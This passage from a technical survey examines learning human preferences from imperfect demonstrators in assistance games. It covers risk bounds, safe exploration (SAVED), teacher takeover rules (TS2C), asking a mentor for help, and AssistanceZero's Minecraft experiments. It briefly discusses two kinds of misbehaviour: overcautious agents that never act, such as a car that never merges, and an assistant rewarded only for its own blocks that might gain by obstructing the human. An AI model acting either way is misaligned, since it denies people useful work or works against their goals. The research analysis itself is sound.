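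The robot can also choose which demonstrations to request. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the value at risk to select them. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a large possible loss from one starting point may come from a decision much later in the trip, where a demonstration would be more useful. They instead look for the starting point from which a demonstration will reveal most about where the robot's policy goes wrong. Theirs was the first such method for noisy demonstrators with a guarantee that the final policy is probably close to the best. The guarantee assumes that the robot knows β.

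#### When the bound is wrong

All of these bounds hold with a probability calculated from the robot's own model of the person, so the robot can't use them to detect that the model is wrong. Brown and Niekum tested this with demonstrators who acted at random 20% of the time. When the robot assumed a β of 50, which suits a near-expert, its bound was often lower than the true loss. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds.

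This could go wrong with the person who took one detour and broke two vases. The short route loses 8 if the vase matters and nothing otherwise. With β = 0.2, there is a 14% chance that the vase matters, so the 95% bound is 8 and the robot asks for more demonstrations. With β = 0.5, the chance is 0.2% and the bound is 0, so the robot stops asking and breaks the vase.

Raising the required confidence helps only if the robot's model of the person is roughly right. With β = 0.5, the robot needs only three trips by the woman who never notices the vase to approve the short route with 99.99% confidence. Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating how reliable people are before collecting demonstrations. This would help with random slips, but her behaviour is perfectly consistent, so the estimate might make the robot trust her even more.

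### The cost of caution

Worst-case planning becomes less useful as the robot considers more ways to cause harm. Suppose that leaving the box where it is carries a penalty of 12, and that the detour crosses a rug. The robot assigns a one-in-a-thousand probability to the owner minding footprints on the rug, which would add 10 to the detour's penalty. The worst-case penalties are now 14 for the short route, 16 for the detour and 12 for doing nothing, so the robot leaves the box where it is. A robot that minimized the average penalty over the worst 5% of outcomes would still take the detour, for which that average is 6.2.

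Planning for the worst case conflicts with the earlier advice to give every possible side effect a weight in θ, because a robot with weights for rugs, curtains, sockets and noise may find a possible harm in every route. Brown, Niekum and Petrik give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Doing nothing may also be unsafe if the box contains someone's medicine.

When Liu and colleagues restricted the possible rewards to weighted sums of known features, the worst cases became more realistic and showed which features the policy was most vulnerable to. But this version lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features absent from training.

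For a household robot, it seems reasonable to apply the strictest rule to a short list of irreversible harms and use tail risk for the rest. Someone still has to write the list, and a robot that treats every breakage as irreversible will be slow around cheap glasses. Asking the owner about the rug would remove the problem more easily than any of these rules, provided the robot can detect that it should ask before stepping on the rug.

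## Exploring with imperfect demonstrations

A robot can ask whether the owner minds footprints on the rug only if it knows that it leaves footprints. Planning under an uncertain reward assumes the robot knows what its actions do. In the box example, the robot knows that the short route breaks the vase but not whether the vase matters. A robot in a real house also has to learn what its actions do, and exploration is dangerous because it involves trying them out.

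In the basic CIRL game, the robot doesn't have to learn what its actions do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* includes the probabilities of what follows each action (the *dynamics*, T) in the game's definition, so θ is the only thing the robot doesn't know.

### Two unknowns instead of one

Suppose there is a gap between the vase and the wall. Going through it takes 5 steps, one fewer than the detour, but the robot can't tell whether the box will fit. If it doesn't, the vase breaks. To put this into the game, the designer supplies a set of possible dynamics instead of a single T, and the robot keeps a joint belief about θ and T:

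P(θ, T | demonstrations) ∝ P(θ, T) × Π [P(a | s, θ, T) × T(s′ | s, a)]

The product runs over the recorded steps. P(a | s, θ, T) is the probability that the person would choose that action, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of what happened next.

An expert who takes the detour settles both questions. If the vase were worthless, they would have taken the short route, and if the box fitted, they would have gone through the gap. A non-expert may simply not have thought of the gap. But the last factor contains no model of the person, so it is equally informative however confused they are. The woman who never notices the vase misleads the robot about θ, yet her trips show exactly what the short route does to a vase. (They show it for a person, though, and a wider robot may hit things that she would miss.)

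The robot can't safely guess T and then infer θ. Skalse and Abate proved that even a slight error about the dynamics the person had in mind can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one.

If nobody has demonstrated going through the gap, the robot has to decide whether to try it. Suppose it knows that the vase matters and thinks there is a 50% chance that the box fits. A failed attempt gives 9 less reward than the detour, while a success saves 1 step on every trip. A robot that maximises its average total reward will try the gap if it expects more than 9 trips. If it thinks there is a 90% chance of breaking the vase, it will still try if it expects more than 81. In general, such a robot will try almost any experiment whose damage is limited if it expects to use the result for long enough.

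If an accident would end all future reward, the possible loss also grows with the number of trips, and the robot may never try anything new. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this "Bayesian paranoia". The post studies a special case of CIRL in which the robot knows neither the reward nor the environment, but can hand any decision to an advisor who knows both.

Inferring a reward doesn't remove the need to explore. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers adversarial IRL methods, which repeatedly look for a reward that separates the expert from the learner. These methods still have to solve a potentially hard exploration problem at least once. The paper suggests giving the learner examples of expert behaviour while it searches for a policy, so that it explores less before finding good states. A demonstrator who is competent but not expert can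 narrow the search in the same way.

### Staying within reach of past successes

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, let a robot explore only where it can plan a way back to the region around past successes. The demonstrations it starts from can be slow, but they must be safe. The user supplies a test for forbidden states, and the only other feedback is whether the robot has reached its goal. The method works as follows:

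1. One group of neural networks learns from the demonstrations how actions change the world, and another learns to estimate the remaining time to the goal.
2. At each moment, the robot generates many short sequences of actions and simulates each one several times.
3. It discards a sequence if too many of the simulations enter a forbidden state, or if any of them ends too far from every state on a past successful run.
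4. From the remaining sequences, it picks the one with the lowest expected cost, takes the first action, and plans again.
5. After a successful run, it adds the states it visited to the record of successes. It retrains the networks after every run.

The robot can leave the familiar region in the middle of a plan if the plan leads back. Each success widens the region, so the robot can gradually improve on the demonstrations.

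In four simulated navigation tasks, three of them with obstacles, the robot never entered a forbidden state while learning. It also succeeded more often than it did with the other reinforcement learning methods that received the same sparse feedback. In later tests, a da Vinci surgical robot had to speed up two movements while staying within 1 cm of the demonstrated path.

| Task | Steps in demonstrations | Steps after learning | Success rate while learning |
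|---|---|---|---|
| Tying a surgical knot | 34 | 22 | Over 75% |
| Figure of eight, one half | 40 | 26 | Over 80% |
| Figure of eight, other half | 40 | 32 | Over 80% |

The surgical robot learned to tie the knot in 50 attempts, which took about an hour, and then succeeded in all 20 trials. Rival methods succeeded less than 5% of the time. The robot occasionally strayed from the permitted path. One likely reason is that its planner accepted a sequence even if up to 20% of the simulations strayed, whereas in the simulated obstacle tasks a single collision ruled a sequence out.

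The permitted distance from past successes also needed tuning. When it was very small, the robot barely explored, and when it was very large, the robot entered unsafe states early in training. Staying close to the demonstrations did not guarantee the intended behaviour either. The robot found a shortcut to the goal where the figure of eight crosses itself, so the researchers split the figure into two halves.

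These demonstrators were non-experts only in that they were slow. For the surgical tasks, the demonstrations were hand-coded movements with a little random noise. SAVED also needs the user to supply a test for forbidden states, which is part of what a CIRL robot is trying to learn. The robot could instead use its own belief about which states are forbidden. If a plan breaks a vase in 20% of simulations, and the probability that the vase matters to the owner is 0.55, the plan has an 11% chance of causing harm the owner cares about. No test of SAVED has used a belief this way, and it would not stop a robot from breaking the vase if the robot was wrongly sure the vase was worthless.

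The alternative to a boundary is a penalty that grows as the robot departs from the demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (2019) argues for the boundary when demonstrators are imperfect. If someone always wanders for 9 steps, a penalty can pull the robot towards wandering even after it has found the 6-step detour, whereas a boundary has no effect while the robot stays inside it. The paper proves that some finite boundary always allows the best policy, but the proof concerns only reward, and a boundary that wide may also allow the robot to break the vase.

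### Letting an imperfect teacher take over

A teacher could instead watch the robot explore and take control when necessary. In many earlier systems, the teacher takes over whenever the learner's action differs from what the teacher would do, which forces the learner to follow the teacher's habits. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a cautious teacher stays behind a slow car, so the learner never gets to overtake.

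Their method, TS2C, compares consequences. Let V be the reward the teacher expects from acting alone, and Q the reward it expects if the learner takes the next action and the teacher does the rest. The teacher takes over when

V − Q > ε

where ε is a chosen tolerance. Suppose the teacher always carries the box by a 9-step route, the vase matters, and ε is 1. If the learner heads for the 6-step detour, the teacher does nothing, because the detour is better. If the learner heads for the short route, which costs 14, the teacher takes over.

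The rule limits how badly the pair can do together. In terms of total discounted reward J,

J(pair) ≥ J(teacher) − (1 − u)ε / (1 − γ)

where u is a measure, from 0 to 1, of how much of their disagreement the teacher overrules. With γ = 0.99 and u near 0, the pair could end up 100ε worse than the teacher, so the tolerance has to be small. There is also a limit on harm, C, if the rule deducts η for each violation:

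C(pair) ≤ C(teacher) + (1 − u)ε / (η(1 − γ)) + [J(pair) − J(teacher)] / η

J here counts only task reward. The last term is a concern because it allows one extra violation for every η by which the pair's task reward exceeds the teacher's. A learner that becomes very good at the task can therefore do more damage and still stay within the limit.

Xue and colleagues tested TS2C in a driving simulator, using strong, medium and weak teachers taken from different stages of another program's training. The learner reached similar performance with all three within 200,000 steps. Two earlier takeover methods did much worse with the weaker teachers and caused more crashes and lane departures. The teacher's interventions also became rare soon after the learner started driving.

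All the teachers were programs, and the method needs the true reward to calculate V and Q. In a CIRL game, the guard would have to use the inferred reward instead. If the robot had concluded from the woman's trips that the vase was worthless, the guard would rate the robot's 4-step route above the 9-step one and not intervene. TS2C also gives the teacher control when its estimates of Q disagree, since this suggests that the state is unfamiliar. But those estimates come from the teacher's own driving, so the disagreement may equally mean that the teacher's performance there is unknown.

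The parenting method of Frye and Feige, described earlier, relies on a person's judgement instead of a reward. Before acting somewhere unfamiliar, the agent may ask the parent about two possible actions, and the parent can reject both. The chance that the agent asks is pᶠ, where f is the number of times it has already asked in places whose immediate surroundings look the same. The table shows results for different values of p in the water experiment, averaged over 1,000 trials.

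| Method | Deaths while learning | Questions before acting | Comparisons afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on past behaviour only | 47 | 0 | 51 |
| Parenting, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The first and last rows involve almost the same number of answers, so nearly all the difference in deaths comes from asking before the action instead of after it. However, a cautious agent keeps asking. With p = 0.99, it must ask 69 questions in similar places before the chance that it asks another falls to a half.

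The parent doesn't have to be good at the task. In a plant-watering test, the parent's own strategy watered about 2 plants per episode. The agent asked for comparisons between clips of its behaviour, starting with single steps and building up to four steps. It needed 4,000 error-free comparisons, but it ended up watering far more plants than the parent and nearly as many as an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which watered more than 5. Frye and Feige also assume that the parent understands the dangers. They suggest showing people a video forecast of each proposed action, which might at least help the woman with the box notice the vase.

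### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple case in which no method can be safe without help. In one world, the first action earns a reward of 1 at every step as long as the robot keeps choosing it, and the second leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In another world, the two actions are swapped. The robot can't tell the worlds apart until it acts, so any method fails in at least one of them.

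Most guarantees in learning theory avoid such cases by assuming that a robot can recover from any mistake. For example, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' result for assistance games compares total reward with about 63% of what the best pair of policies would have earned, so a disaster counts as one bad step among many.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure an agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The overall chance is the product of each round's probability of avoiding catastrophe, which depends on the action taken. The agent never observes these probabilities, which suits a CIRL robot because its policy can't depend on past rewards.

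To learn about an action without trying it, the agent needs advice from one situation to apply in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume *local generalization*, which means that using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

Even so, their first theorem shows that unless the agent keeps asking questions at a steady rate, in some environments it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one section is useless in another. With 10,000 sections, a million rounds, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the agent asks nothing about at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrongly in about half of those. Each wrong action carries an average risk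 of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result requires the mentor's behaviour to follow a rule from a class simple enough to learn. (The class must have either finite VC dimension, with some randomness in the situations, or finite Littlestone dimension.) The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate rules and occasionally asks the mentor a question at random to update the weights. It also asks before taking any action the mentor has never recommended in a similar situation. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps each mistake small. As the planned run gets longer, the *total* extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds with a question both go to zero.

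The guarantee is only relative to the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 1,000 risk per round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds, and an agent that matches this meets the guarantee. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

#### Earning reward as well

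An agent can avoid catastrophe without doing anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the guarantee to reward, in worlds where actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. This penalizes the agent for drifting into a bad situation, whereas some earlier definitions would count an agent as successful if it walked into a trap and then behaved as well as possible there.

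The proof splits the agent's shortfall into two parts, one from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have and one from choosing worse actions in the situations it reaches. The earlier guarantee limits both because it holds at once for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. One can therefore choose a definition that includes reaching situations the mentor would not have reached.

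The bounds on lost reward and on the number of questions both grow roughly as N^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where N is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when n is 1, 100,000 when n is 2, and 530,000 when n is 10. Describing a robot's situation in a furnished room would take far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" in such cases and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also depends on measuring similarity perfectly, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is an open problem.

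They suggest that an initial set of recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions. This is similar to the proposal examined here, in which the agent starts with demonstrations and then asks about what they don't cover. Their theorems don't cover this combination, and their agent matches the mentor without inferring what the mentor wants.

#### Sloppy but never dangerous

Kosoy's 2019 result compares the robot with the best possible policy, so the robot can end up performing much better than its advisor. The robot knows the reward but not the dynamics, and it considers a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. The advisor can be arbitrarily inefficient, as long as they never enter a trap and have at least a small chance of choosing the best action.

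The robot repeatedly picks a hypothesis in proportion to its probability and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the advisor might take that action. If so, the action must be safe, because this advisor never does anything fatal. If not, the robot lets the advisor act and learns from the result. Planning 10,000 times further ahead raises the bound on the number of times the robot defers to the advisor only about tenfold.

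This theorem is the most encouraging one for learning from non-experts, but it conflicts with the usual Boltzmann model of them, in which the demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability, including fatal ones. If the robot's hypotheses described its advisor that way, every action would pass the check, and the robot would never ask for help.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows a Boltzmann-like advisor in a setting where the robot must also learn the reward. But the advisor has to become more careful as the robot plans further ahead. For example, an advisor might choose among a trap, an action that wastes a step, and an action that earns a reward. For a horizon of 1,000 steps, the theorem's condition implies roughly that the advisor picks the rewarding action 10% more often than the wasteful one, but falls into the trap with a probability of about 10⁻⁴³. Nobody avoids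 traps that reliably, although people can easily favor the rewarding action by that margin.

Kosoy also considers advisors who have beliefs about the world instead of knowledge. The robot then learns to do as well as possible given those beliefs, so with the woman who doesn't know about the vase as its advisor, it would learn to act in ways that break vases.

### What clumsy demonstrators add

A robot that copies an expert almost perfectly can still end up in states the expert never visited, because small errors accumulate. Xue and colleagues use a standard bound on this drift. With γ = 0.99, if the robot's choices differ from the expert's by 0.5 percentage points on average, the bound allows it to spend almost half its time in different states. The expert's demonstrations don't show it what to do there. A demonstration from someone who went off course and recovered can help, and SAVED would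 add every state in that demonstration to the region the robot can return to.

Inefficient demonstrations do little harm by themselves. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared demonstrations averaging 78 steps with others averaging 118 on their simplest navigation task. The robot got below 30 steps in under ten attempts with either set. In a task with an obstacle, it learned from demonstrations that took five times as long as its final route, and although learning was somewhat unstable, there were no collisions. One comparison algorithm learned slightly faster from the slower demonstrations, perhaps because longer recordings contain more data.

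But all of these demonstrations were safe. Wang and colleagues found that demonstrations with collisions can also help if the robot uses them to judge situations and doesn't copy them.

Near misses are a harder case, since they look like successes. If the box brushes the vase and the vase wobbles but stays up, the recording contains a lot of information about how much contact a vase can take. Plaut and colleagues say their model leaves out learning from bad but survivable experiences. SAVED would learn from the wobble through its model of the dynamics, but it would also count the trip as a success. Suppose someone carries the box past the vase with 3 cm to spare, and the robot treats everything within 5 cm of a successful state as familiar. The familiar region then includes the vase's position, and only the test for forbidden states keeps the robot away from it.

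### Lucky demonstrations and the people who give them

A dangerous place can also look safe because a demonstrator was lucky. If a wet patch of floor causes a fall on one crossing in ten, three people will all cross without falling 73% of the time. A robot that crosses it 100 times will fall about ten times. Methods that infer constraints from safe demonstrations have the same weakness.

Ruling out rare accidents takes far more data than people usually provide. To be 95% confident that the risk of a fall is below 1 in 1,000 per crossing, the robot would need about 3,000 crossings without a fall. Keeping only the successful runs makes the risk even harder to estimate. If nine people cross a patch of ground safely and a tenth person falls, the successful runs show nine crossings and no falls. The robot should therefore keep the failed runs, even if it never imitates them, and use them to estimate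 the rate of falls at each place.

Demonstrating a hazard can injure the demonstrator. The recordings from which a robot would learn most about wet floors, hot pans and ladders are the most dangerous to make, and a novice is more likely than an expert to have an accident. Research results can hide these injuries. In their driving experiments, Xue and colleagues give pure imitation a training cost of zero because the learner doesn't drive during training, which leaves out any crashes by whoever supplied the demonstrations. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's regret against the mentor, so their guarantees don't count harm that the mentor would have caused or suffered anyway.

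Takeovers create a further risk because the backup driver is inside the car and the robot hands over control in situations that are unfamiliar to it. A non-expert may never have been in such a situation either, and has less time to think than someone answering a question in advance.

A CIRL game can represent all this, because the shared reward depends on the human's actions as well as the robot's. If θ includes the person's safety, the best pair of human and robot policies won't have the person climb a ladder to teach the robot something of little value. If θ leaves it out, the robot may ignore the danger of a demonstration and consider only what it can learn from it. Designers can reduce the danger directly by recording people only in tasks they would do anyway, and by using simulators or remote control for the rest. With remote control, a mistake damages the robot or the vase instead of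 injuring the person. However, someone operating a robot from another room may be less careful than they would be with their own hands near the pan, and the robot would learn from that carelessness.

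## Solving and testing the whole game

The information a robot can get from a demonstration depends on how the person chose it, and a person who wants to teach will choose it based on how the robot will interpret it. A planner therefore has to work out both policies together. In Theorem 1, an imaginary coordinator does this, and it has to consider every rule the human could follow.

### Skipping the rules nobody would follow

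Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to ignore nearly all of these rules. Their method plans backwards from the end of the game, so by the time it reaches a given step it already knows how the robot will respond later to each human action. The human knows θ. For each θ, the planner can therefore calculate what each human action is worth:

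Q(s, aᴴ; θ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) × V(s′; θ, aᴴ)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V is the reward that follows if the robot carries out its planned response to aᴴ. A rational human picks the action with the highest Q, so the planner discards the others and searches only over the robot's actions, and the resulting plan is still optimal.

Suppose the human carries one box while the robot watches, and the robot plans to copy the route with a second box. If the vase matters, the total penalty for the two trips is 12 by the detour and 28 by the short route. If the vase is worthless, the totals are 12 and 8. The planner can therefore work out directly that the human will take the detour if the vase matters and the short route if it doesn't, without evaluating the other three possible rules.

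Malik and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen where the human and robot add ingredients and only the human knows the recipe. With three possible recipes and two ingredients, the new method cut planning time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds. Approximate versions of the new method solved larger games, including one with about 10 billion states.

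The same calculation works for a human who is not perfectly rational. The planner replaces the human's single best action with a probability for each action. These probabilities can follow any formula that depends on the Q-values, including the Boltzmann model.

Because the Q-values now include everything the robot will do afterwards, the model implausibly predicts that a clumsy person slips less often the more times a robot will copy her. With β = 0.2, someone who values the vase and works alone breaks it on 17% of trips. If a robot will copy her once, the same mistake is twice as bad, and the model lowers the chance to 4%. If the robot will copy her ten times, the chance is about 1 in 44 million. Someone deciding between two routes may well think harder when more depends on the choice, but nobody becomes millions of times less likely to slip. A robot using this model would treat a slip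 as almost conclusive evidence that the vase is worthless.

### Teaching and interpreting at the same time

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had already solved small CIRL games with a noisy human who teaches. The difficulty is circular: the human's choice depends on how the robot will update its belief, and the right update depends on how the human chooses. They look for a solution in which three things agree:

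1. The human picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q includes the benefit of a better-informed robot.
2. The robot uses those probabilities to update its belief.
3. The robot takes the action with the highest expected Q under its belief.

The planner solves for all three together, again working backwards from the end. It assumes that the human sees the robot's action before choosing her own, and that she can work out what the robot believes.

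In one example, a human wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. On her second turn she does nothing. A robot that takes her behaviour literally fails to work out what she wants, but one that expects her to teach it reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. The table gives the success rates in a version with four recipes.

| Human's β | Expert human, literal robot | Teaching human, interpreting robot |
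|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The cooperative solution helps a great deal when people are fairly reliable and hardly at all when they are very noisy. But the table changes both players at once, so we can't tell from it which player's change produces the gain. A later experiment by Malik and colleagues varied them separately. When the simulated human taught, the team made the right recipe more than 90% of the time, averaged over the robot's assumptions about her, even if she was noisy. When she ignored the robot's need to learn, success fell to about 70% if she was rational and 40% if she was not. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the human's teaching, which fits Milli and Dragan's finding that a literal robot does reasonably well with a teacher.

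Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. Each worked with a virtual CIRL robot and a virtual IRL robot on tasks where the worst possible outcome was the wrong meal, and knew which robot expected to be taught. The CIRL robot's advantage was not statistically significant over all the tasks (p = 0.08), and was clear only with five recipes, the hardest case. Ten people preferred the CIRL robot. Many said they had behaved the same way with both robots, which mildly supports the idea that people teach without prompting.

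Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may not be unique. The planner and the person could settle on different solutions, as with the two codes in the lava example.

### AssistanceZero

These kitchens have a handful of recipes, whereas the game in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the human can see θ, the blueprint of the finished house. Both players receive a reward of 1 for an action that brings the world closer to the blueprint and −1 for one that takes it further away.

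#### Modelling the builders

To model the human, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers then compared eight models of three kinds. Some learned to build by reinforcement learning, including one that approximates a Boltzmann human. Others imitated the recordings. The third kind, called piKL, starts from an imitation model and uses search to shift its choices towards higher reward. The table compares four of the eight with the real builders, and a lower prediction error is better.

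| Model | Error in predicting people building alone | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The Boltzmann-like model predicted actions worst and built far too quickly, which matters for the whole proposal because much of the theory assumes people behave like that model. The imitation model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell well behind real builders. The piKL model came close on both measures, and assistants trained with piKL models generally worked best with the other simulated humans too.

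A model learned from recordings can reproduce people's habits and mistakes without anyone having to explain them. But the researchers knew the blueprint in every recording, and nobody has a comparable specification of a homeowner's values.

#### The search

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and the score. The building assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor which blocks are right, so its network predicts both from the history of the game. It also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the reward still to come. The search works as follows:

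1. Pick an assistant action to try in simulation, favouring those that the network suggests or that have done well so far.
2. Sample a human action from the network's prediction.
3. Score the two actions by their average reward over the predicted blueprints.
4. Continue until the simulation reaches a situation the search has not yet examined, then add the network's estimate of later reward.
5. Use the result to revise the values of the actions that led there.

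After 100 simulations, the assistant chooses an action, favouring those the search tried most. The network trains on completed games, where the true blueprint is available. Its prediction of the blueprint serves as the robot's belief about θ. The search maximises the average reward under that belief, so it gives no extra weight to avoiding unlikely but serious mistakes.

#### Baselines and people

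PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, hardly learned to help. Most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so PPO learned early on to build almost nothing. When paired with an imitation-based human model, a basic PPO assistant contributed 0% of the house, and the best of many tuned versions contributed 7%. AssistanceZero contributed 27% and cut the human's place and break actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well with search switched off after training, so its advantage came from what the network had learned.

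The main comparison used the piKL human and two assistants modelled on how companies train language models.

| Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | Human's actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the human's next action | 2% | 240 |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 3% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

The imitator learned from only nine sessions with an expert helper, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings to make the best use of them.

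Sixteen study participants then each built the same house five times, once for practice and then alone and with each of three assistants in varying order. They rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

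#### What nobody counted

Laidlaw and colleagues did not measure harmful or unwanted actions separately. A wrong block loses 1 point, but the supply of blocks is unlimited and either player can undo the mistake, so the game has no irreversible damage, such as a broken vase. The blueprint also covers every position in the world, so θ leaves out nothing that the assistant could damage. Many real side effects are damage to things the goal leaves out.

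The share of the house built by the assistant is measured as correct changes minus wrong ones, so it can hide a lot of damage. An assistant that makes 300 correct changes and 200 wrong ones scores the same as one that makes 100 correct changes and no wrong ones. One PPO variant scored −14%, meaning it undid more than it built. The researchers also improved PPO by rewarding it only for its own blocks, but they warn that this "could be dangerous" because such an assistant might gain by preventing the human from building.

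### Guarantees that depend on the human

Two papers from July 2026 offer stronger mathematical results than AssistanceZero, in exchange for stronger assumptions about the human.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game with many short rounds, in which the human's preference θ can change each round. The human sees θ and acts, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward. A plan for the assistant assigns one response to each human action, so the human only has to pick the action whose response suits the current θ. A useful response adds less to a plan that already contains many others. This property, called *submodularity*, lets a fast algorithm approach about 63% of the best possible reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

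This guarantee requires the human to run the planning algorithm on every past θ, play the human half of its plan, and change plans rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Meanwhile, the assistant learns which response to each human action earns the most reward. It catches up faster if the two share a codebook for announcing changes of plan. Few experts would do any of this, and a non-expert who breaks vases by accident is even less likely to.

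The assistant also sees its reward after every round, which the original CIRL game does not allow. The sequence of preferences has to be fixed before the game starts, so the result doesn't cover people whose preferences change in response to the assistant's actions.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an algorithm fast enough to run while the robot is working with someone. For each goal, it calculates what a human who ignores the robot would do, how a literal robot would respond, and which action a teaching human would therefore choose. If each goal has a different best signal, and signalling loses no reward, the robot can infer the goal from a single human action and the result is optimal. If either condition fails, the algorithm reports that it doesn't apply. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals, human actions and robot actions.

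These conditions are hard to meet with side effects. If a room contains ten objects and the owner may or may not care about each, there are 1,024 possible goals, and the human would need at least 1,024 distinct actions to signal them. The paperclip game also fails to meet the conditions, because the human gives up some immediate reward by teaching. The same is true of a human who demonstrates a task in 8 steps when 6 would do.

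The guarantee also requires the human to teach with perfect rationality. In the block-building example, suppose the robot gives the wide shape a starting probability of 25% and the human signals that shape by placing a block at the side. If the human's β is 5 and the paper's other assumptions hold, the probability rises to about 86%. If β is 1, it rises to only 40%, and the robot still builds the wrong shape.

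### Assistance games in conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be θ. One language model would play the human, and another would judge whether the task was done. An assistant that doesn't know the task would have a reason to ask questions, and fooling the simulated human would not earn it any reward, because the judge can see the description.

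*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) sets up a game of this kind for agents that talk with a user and can also act in an outside environment. The assistant plans with a fixed model of how a user with a given intent would behave, so its plan is optimal only for that model. The benchmark uses a different simulator for the user, which makes it a better test than most of the experiments above, where the human behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts.

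### Existing tests of side effects and exploration

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a set of small environments for testing safety, including one for side effects and one for unsafe exploration. Each environment has a reward that the agent learns from and a performance score that it never sees.

In the side-effects environment, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The shortest route pushes a box somewhere the agent can't move it back from. Only the hidden score includes a penalty for this, which is 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. In the exploration environment, a robot on an island has to reach a goal without ever entering the water, even during training. It always observes its distance from the water, so it doesn't have to fall in to discover the hazard.

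The hidden score is worth copying because it lets researchers judge a robot by something its designer forgot to reward. Two other choices are less suitable for judging this proposal. The score combines safety with success at the task, so an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal and traps the box. The researchers also discarded the worst quarter of training runs, which matter most in a safety test, to make their results less variable.

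Leike and colleagues left out reward learning and problems with several agents because these were harder to express as grids. Their environments therefore contain nobody to learn from. Later environments fill some of the gaps:

| Environment | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | Whether an agent avoids harm that its reward omits, or stays safe while learning | Whether demonstrations help |
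| The rooms from Shah and colleagues | Whether inferred preferences work better than impact penalties | Harm during exploration, or how real people's mistakes affect the robot |
| The Minecraft building game | Whether an assistant can infer a complex goal while working with real people | Irreversible harm, or harm to things outside θ |

Leike and colleagues describe their gridworlds as minimal checks. A robot that fails in them is unlikely to be safe in harder environments. Passing doesn't show that a robot is safe in general, because it may have learned only to avoid pushing boxes into corners.

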